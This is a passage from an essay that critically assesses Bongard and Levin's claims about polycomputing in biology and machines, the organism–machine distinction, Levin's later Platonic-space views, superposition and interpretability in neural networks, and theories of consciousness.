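Overlapping genes are the clearest case of one material that can be read in two ways. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid, a building block of proteins. The sequence GCATGGACA gives alanine, tryptophan and threonine if reading starts at the first letter. If it starts at the third, the triplets are ATG and GAC, which give methionine and aspartic acid. The starting point has the same role as frequency in the sheet of grains. But cells make proteins from RNA copies of the gene, and two ribosomes (the machines that read the copies) can't occupy the same letters of one copy at once. The DNA also does little beyond storing the sequence, so overlapping genes may be closer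 to two messages in one text than to two computations.

In 2022, Jian Zhou and colleagues reported that an orb-weaving spider hears through its web, whose sound-sensitive surface is up to 10,000 times larger than the spider's own. Bongard and Levin count the web as both an ear and a trap, but holding a fly isn't a computation. A better example would be the web carrying two signals, the sound of something approaching and the struggles of an insect already caught. If the spider can tell them apart when both shake the same thread, the web is providing two results at once. Even then, the web mostly passes vibrations along, and the spider's nervous system probably does most of the computing.

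Mitochondria supply cells with energy, and in some light-sensing cells they also act as tiny lenses. This is a good example of overloading, but neither function is a computation here. Similarly, a gene that affects both bone and blood may simply make one protein that different tissues use.

The bioelectric networks look more promising. Cells use ion channels, pores that let charged particles through, to regulate their internal chemistry. Bongard and Levin cite evidence that the same channels form circuits across whole tissues that help direct growth and regeneration. In planarian flatworms and axolotls, nerve cells also use these mechanisms to guide behaviour at the same time. It is unclear whether these processes compute different results. If two processes respond to the same voltage in the same way, there is one result with two uses, as when a logic gate's output runs to two lamps.

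### Why evolution might overload its parts

Bongard and Levin argue that evolution would work poorly without polycomputing. Many parts of an organism may depend on one mechanism, so changing it to add a function risks breaking something else. If a cell instead evolves a way to use an existing signal, it gains an advantage without disrupting anything else that uses the signal. Bongard and Levin offer the gene networks as proof that this is possible, since the networks' memory was available without any change to their structure.

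That example fits the argument only partly. Training leaves the connections the same, but it makes lasting changes to the activity of genes that other parts of the cell may depend on. Learning can therefore interfere with the cell's other functions. Merely listening can interfere too, because a molecule that detects a signalling protein by binding to it leaves less of that protein available to the rest of the cell. Evolution also has other ways to add functions safely. For instance, genes sometimes duplicate by accident, and one copy can then change while the other keeps doing the old job. This makes it hard to accept Bongard and Levin's stronger claim that biology could not work otherwise. They are more cautious about why overloading is so common, and leave open whether it is efficient, robust or simply easy for evolution to find.

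Their other argument concerns mutations with more than one effect. A mutation might do something useful in one part of a tadpole's body but also put its mouth in the wrong place. Bongard and Levin report that a displaced mouth moves to the right position by itself, so the tadpole survives and selection can act on the useful effect. If development followed a fixed plan, the tadpole would starve and the useful effect would be lost.

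Experiments with eyes support the general idea. When researchers put a developing eye on a tadpole's tail, it still forms an eye, and it can provide vision by connecting to the spinal cord instead of directly to the brain. Levin's group built a machine that automatically trains and tests tadpoles, partly to study this kind of vision. No frog ancestor needed eyes on its tail, so the cells evidently solve a problem they did not evolve to solve.

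All of this is good evidence that development can correct itself, and it makes the evolutionary story plausible. It's weaker evidence for polycomputing, because the mouth moves in one place while the useful effect develops in another, which is parallel processing by Bongard and Levin's distinction. Self-correction can also slow evolution, since a mutation whose harm stays hidden can persist in the population.

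Xenobots are a stronger example of unplanned abilities, because evolution can't have selected frog skin cells for building new bodies out of loose cells. Bongard and Levin conclude that evolution produces general problem-solvers rather than solutions to particular problems, and that the frog genome contains what is needed to make both a tadpole and a xenobot.

A given skin cell either lies flat on a tadpole or helps to move a xenobot, depending on its surroundings. Similarly, the silicon beam can perform any of six logic functions, but it has to be retuned to switch between them. The cell would count as polycomputing only if it did both jobs at once, and nobody claims that it does.

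### Rife, or shown only in vibrating materials?

Bongard and Levin say that only vibrating materials had been shown to polycompute, because the results must sit at different peaks of a frequency spectrum. Their definition of polycomputing doesn't require this, and they immediately add that other materials might keep results apart in other ways. They then consider whether brains might fail to polycompute, since neurons work mainly with chemicals and ions, and suggest that mechanical signals between neurons could make it possible. Yet in the same discussion, they describe non-neural cells' ability to polycompute as already proven.

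The restriction to vibrating materials and the claim that biology is rife with polycomputing are compatible only if they use different standards. For the grains, engineers named two functions in advance and measured both at one spot. For most of the biological examples, Bongard and Levin require only that a mechanism have several uses that someone could usefully describe as computations. By the standard they apply to the grains, the claim about biology is a hypothesis.

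A researcher could test for polycomputing in a particular gene network. Suppose two chemical inputs affect one signalling protein, and two genes respond to that protein. The researcher could attach a red fluorescent marker to one gene and a green marker to the other, then apply all four combinations of the inputs. The two colours would have to follow different functions of the inputs, such as AND and XOR. If both followed AND, the cell would be using one result twice. The measurements would also have to come from single cells, because a dish in which half the cells computed AND and half computed XOR would look the same on average as one in which every cell computed both.

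Researchers would also need to measure the signalling protein's activity, since the inputs might reach the two genes by separate routes. Many signalling proteins act in pulses, so one gene might respond to the protein's average level and the other to how often it pulses. If that one protein's activity contained both answers, and the cell lost only one of two benefits when one gene's response was blocked, the network would meet the definition of polycomputing without any mechanical vibration.

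## The line between organisms and machines, and what follows for AI

Polycomputing is part of a larger argument by Bongard and Levin that organisms and machines are not two fundamentally different kinds of thing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. "Machine" no longer means only a device that people build and program to carry out steps in a fixed order. Some machines work in parallel, behave partly at random, come out of an evolutionary search, or exploit properties of their materials that nobody yet understands.
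2. For each feature that supposedly separates organisms from machines, there are intermediate or hybrid cases.
3. So there is no single objective answer to whether an organism is a machine or a computer, only better and worse descriptions for a given observer.

Bongard and Levin say that the question of whether organisms are machines has no flat answer, but they also write that evolution "would not work at all if living things were not machines". By "machines" they mean predictable systems that reliably harness the laws of physics to produce useful outcomes. Hardly anyone denies that organisms are machines in that sense. People who say that organisms are not machines usually mean something narrower by the word.

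### Three supposed differences

Bongard and Levin list nine common distinctions, with counterexamples to each. They cite materials that compute and learn as counterexamples to the distinction between software and hardware. The sheet of grains, for example, has no program apart from its arrangement of soft and stiff disks. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a cell can't be a machine because it has no separate software. But the distinction holds in another of their examples, "deep physical neural networks". Engineers feed a material both the input and a set of adjustable parameters, and training changes the parameters but not the material. The parameters are much like software. So the distinction fits some machines and not others, but that doesn't make it a matter of perspective.

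Bongard and Levin challenge the distinction between made and evolved things by citing artefacts produced by evolutionary algorithms. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit came to depend on parts of the chip that had no wired connection to the output. Nobody designed it in the ordinary sense, but Thompson chose the task and how to score the circuits, which no one does in natural selection.

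The distinction between being intelligent and faking it is harder to assess. Bongard and Levin's counterexamples are AI systems that seem to pass verbal, visual or physical Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Their evidence in 2023 was thin, consisting of the language model GPT-3, an image generator, and an article arguing that a physical version of the test was needed. AI systems have since become far more capable. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, a system that reliably solves them isn't faking, but if it means understanding or experience, passing the test doesn't settle whether the system is intelligent.

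### Organisms that serve their own ends

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson instead draws the line at purpose. In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), he argues that organisms are intrinsically purposive, meaning that they serve their own ends, while machines serve ends that someone sets from outside. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who defined organic beings by an internal purpose (*Machine, organism and language*, 2026).

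Organisms and machines differ in how their parts relate to the whole. People make the parts of a car before the car exists, and the parts work for the driver. A cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, and these keep the cell alive. In a 1952 article that *From technique to normativity* quotes, the philosopher Georges Canguilhem similarly argued that an organism builds, regulates and repairs itself, whereas a machine needs a mechanic to build it and someone to watch over it. A car that stops running is still a car, but according to *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), an organism whose self-maintenance ends is no longer a living system.

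None of the three counterexamples above is relevant to this difference. The sheet of grains does not make its disks, and it gains nothing from computing AND. Bongard and Levin could reply that engineers may one day build machines that maintain themselves. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, a March 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Levin largely agrees that the machines people have made so far are nothing like life, but he expects such claims to have "a very short shelf-life".

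That concedes much of Nicholson's point for the present. It may not refute him in the future either, because his criterion concerns how a system is organised, not what it is made of or where it came from. A robot that produced its own parts and acted to keep itself going would arguably be an artificial organism. The criterion also handles many hybrids. A person with a pacemaker is an organism with a machine inside, and a xenobot is a living thing whose shape people can influence.

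A dairy cow serves both her own purposes and a farmer's, so the two kinds can coexist, but her own would remain if the farmer left. Frozen embryos are a harder case because their self-maintenance stops and later resumes.

Cases like these may well form a continuum. In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin says that a continuum should be the null hypothesis, because embryos develop and species evolve gradually, and that anyone who wants sharp categories has to argue for them. But a distinction can be objective even if its boundary is blurred, like the one between day and night. If self-maintenance comes in degrees, a researcher could measure how many of its own parts a system makes and repairs, and the result wouldn't depend on which description someone found useful. Bongard and Levin's second premise therefore supports the claim that the line isn't sharp, but not the claim that there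 is no objective answer. Embryos are also a poor example of a continuum between machines and organisms, because a fertilised egg is already alive and maintaining itself. Its growth into a person may show how a mind develops gradually, but not how a machine becomes an organism.

The weak point in Nicholson's argument is the step from self-maintenance to purpose. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so in a sense it keeps itself going, but it has no purpose of its own. Defenders reply that an organism's parts also produce and constrain one another. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (2026) examines what kind of purpose such an account explains. Even if it explains little, a cell is still organised differently from a car.

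Nicholson accepts that comparing organisms to machines can be useful in research, but denies that this makes the comparison a correct theory of what organisms are. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related criticism of computational neuroscience in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She argues that brains are so complicated that scientists have to simplify them, but that it is a mistake to confuse a successful simplification with the brain itself. Treating neurons as computing elements, for example, leaves out much of what living cells do.

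Chirimuuta agrees with Bongard and Levin that models are partial and that scientists choose them for a purpose, but she draws a nearly opposite lesson. For Bongard and Levin, saying that the brain is a computer in some context means that computational models of it succeed there. Chirimuuta thinks this success doesn't show that a computer running the same model would share the brain's other properties. Her caution seems right about AI, because a property the model leaves out, such as metabolism, might matter.

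### Levin's later position

In the *Noema* essay, Levin rejects equally the claim that living things are machines and the claim that they are not. Treating a body as a mechanical device works for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist, and he thinks neither has discovered what the body really is. He treats words such as "machine" and "mind" as proposals for how to interact with a system, to be judged by results. The 2023 paper takes the same pluralist view but also states flatly that life is a machine. Levin goes further in the essay, arguing that machine metaphors don't fully describe machines either, and that even simple algorithms have abilities their programmers did not expect.

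In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), Levin and Watson likewise find mechanist and computationalist frameworks inadequate. They reject a dualism of machine and mind, and propose that cognition extends down through every level of a living system.

In *Ingressing Minds* (September 2026), Levin more radically suggests that patterns of form and behaviour exist in a non-physical space, as mathematical truths do on a Platonist view, and that some of these patterns are minds. He proposes that bodies let these patterns enter, or "ingress" into, the physical world. He calls traditional computationalist views of life and mind insufficient, but still rejects the divide between organisms and machines because he thinks any physical construct can express such patterns to some degree.

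In *A short argument on Platonic Space*, Levin (2026) argues that some facts are not physical, such as the distribution of prime numbers, which no change in the constants of physics would alter. He says people discover these facts rather than create them, and evolution can exploit them without producing them. Many mathematicians would accept this much. The difficult step is the next one, from mathematical facts that limit what matter can do to minds that exist in the same way. One can believe that the number *e* is not a physical object and still think cells and their chemistry explain how a flatworm grows two heads.

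Levin wrote on X that, of all his unpopular positions, this one had "by far generated the most pushback", according to Natalie Wolchover's essay in Quanta Magazine, *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026). The essay soon drew more criticism. In *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, the evolutionary biologist Coyne (2026) called the theory untestable and compared its reasoning to intelligent design, though he said he had not yet read Levin's paper. He preferred another explanation from Wolchover's essay, that anthrobots (clusters of human cells that swim and help damaged nerve tissue regrow) may be reviving behaviour that was useful to single-celled ancestors.

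The physicist Sara Walker, a former collaborator of Levin's, offers a similar explanation, according to *Разум существует за пределами материи* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the *Quanta* essay. She also disputes what Levin infers from bubble sort, a program that orders a list by swapping neighbouring numbers. When Levin's team stopped some of the numbers from moving, the program sometimes made the list less orderly before bringing it closer to the correct order, which nobody had programmed it to do. Walker answers that simple rules can have surprising results when a program repeats them many times. This seems sufficient, since every swap still follows from the rules.

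Levin says his ideas are already driving new research, but an idea can inspire good experiments that don't test it. Testing the Platonic hypothesis would require a result that it predicts and that ordinary biology and mathematics rule out.

Levin's later position differs from the 2023 paper most clearly in method. In that paper, he and Bongard wanted to avoid debates about what things really are, and treated all scientific concepts as metaphors. Levin's later claim that non-physical minds act on matter is about what really exists, whether or not anyone finds it useful. His view of computation has changed less, because the 2023 paper had also rejected the traditional picture of a computer. Bongard did not co-write *Ingressing Minds*, the *Noema* essay or the paper with Watson, so there is no reason to attribute Levin's later views to him.

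### Overlapping features in neural networks

Superposition, one of the 20 examples in Bongard and Levin's list of biological polycomputing, comes partly from AI. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If each feature had its own dimension, a layer with two dimensions could store only two features. With superposition, the layer can store more by giving them overlapping directions.

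Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. The network stores the active features by adding up their arrows. To read a feature, it measures how far the total points along that feature's arrow. An arrow gives 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A rectifier then removes this interference by turning negative numbers into 0.

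| Active features | Readings of A, B and C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method works perfectly for one active feature, gives half the correct reading for two, and fails completely for three, so it is useful only when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements under that condition.

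This is compact storage, but so far it isn't polycomputing. The three readers get back only what went in, whereas neither AND nor XOR was among the inputs to the sheet of grains. A network can compute those two functions as well, with just two neurons. For input bits *x* and *y*, let

p = x + y

q = x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative

Then *q* is AND, and *p* − 2*q* is XOR. Two later parts of the network can read different functions from the same pair of neurons at the same time. This isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as results.

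Networks can also compute in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Kaarel Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that approximately computes the AND of every pair of *m* features, provided that few features are active at once. The number of pairs grows roughly as *m*², but the number of neurons grows only as about *m*^(2/3). Each neuron must therefore contribute to many results, and different readers can use different results, which is much closer to what Bongard and Levin mean by polycomputing.

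Whether the results are in the same place depends on what counts as the material. In the sheet, both answers are vibrations of one disk. On an ordinary chip, each neuron's value has its own memory location, and the features overlap only in the abstract space of the network's activity. So the network may polycompute even though the chip performs many separate multiplications.

### What is this network really computing?

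Bongard and Levin say that biologists must drop the question of what a system is "really computing". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, have faced a similar problem. Without drawing on Bongard and Levin, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They borrowed the question from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it.

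Méloux and colleagues used Boolean functions and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One strategy was to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and then interpret it. Several circuits worked, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The other strategy was to start with an algorithm and look for activity in the network that matched it. Several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activity. The researchers suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the available ones let people predict and manipulate the network, which is very close to Bongard and Levin's test.

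Méloux and colleagues' explanations, though, are rival accounts of one behaviour, as when two people disagree about how a pupil got the right answer to a sum. Polycomputing requires more than one result, so it is not the same as having many explanations.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can match any algorithm if researchers may translate between the two in arbitrarily complicated ways. They also found a perfect match between untrained language models and an algorithm for a simple grammatical task that the models could not do. As with the rock, the match comes from the translation. Allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, avoids this problem, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple the translations must be.

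The question has one answer if it concerns which output the network gives for each input. It may have several if it concerns the algorithm inside, though experiments can still rule out most candidates. The possibility of polycomputing raises a separate worry for anyone checking an AI system for safety, because an accurate account of one computation doesn't show that the network performs no others. Similarly, someone who measured only the derivative in Mousa and Nouh's simulated material would miss the integral.

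### Several selves and the problem of consciousness

Bongard and Levin extend the argument from computations to minds. They expect that attributing a single self to a system will become increasingly hard to defend, because many systems contain several selves, both at different scales and superimposed in the same part. Their biological examples include dissociative identity disorder and patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres.

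This puts them in conflict with neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to the theory, consciousness is integrated information, roughly the degree to which a system's causal structure as a whole goes beyond that of its parts. A brain contains countless overlapping systems, such as the whole cortex and the cortex minus one neuron, and many of them have some integrated information. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the overlapping system with the most integrated information is conscious. Without this postulate, one head would contain a vast number of slightly different minds. Bongard and Levin quote the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who calls the postulate the theory's most controversial, and they predict that polycomputing will eventually rule it out.

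Polycomputing doesn't seem to refute the postulate, which exists because a brain has many viable descriptions. Finding more of them is therefore no evidence against it. The theory also measures a system's causal structure, not how many useful results observers can read from it. To refute the postulate, researchers would need evidence of two conscious minds that overlap in the same tissue. Split-brain patients don't provide it, because if they have two minds, these presumably occupy different hemispheres. Dissociative identity disorder could be better evidence, but only if the identities are conscious at the same time rather than in turn.

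Observer-relative computation is a bigger problem for computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whether in neurons or silicon. Whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on who is observing them. But suppose that running program P is enough for pain, and that a chip runs P under one interpretation and a painless program Q under another, equally useful one. If neither interpretation is more correct, there seems to be no fact about whether the chip is in pain.

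A functionalist can follow Chalmers and reply that a system's causal structure determines which computations it performs. The chip might then really run both P and Q, and so be in pain whatever else it computes. This reply keeps consciousness objective by rejecting Bongard and Levin's view of computation. It also allows one chip to have several minds if it runs several programs of the right kind.

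Another reply is that the system's own parts can be the observers, so it needs no outside observer. But parasites count as observers too, and one that found a new way to read its host's neurons would add a computation without changing the neurons. If computation were enough for consciousness, the parasite could give its host a second mind just by reading it. Counting only internal observers avoids this, but it requires an objective boundary between inside and outside, and Bongard and Levin distrust that kind of boundary.

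Bongard and Levin don't claim that computation is enough for consciousness, and Levin now rejects the idea. In *Noema*, he argues that we shouldn't judge whether a synthetic system has a mind by the algorithm it follows, any more than we should judge whether a human has one by the laws of chemistry. In a Substack post, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he describes his model as dualist and says that people who build robots or AI systems give consciousness a way into the physical world rather than create it. On that view, whether a machine has a mind doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the machine, but Levin has yet to offer an accepted test for which machines have one.
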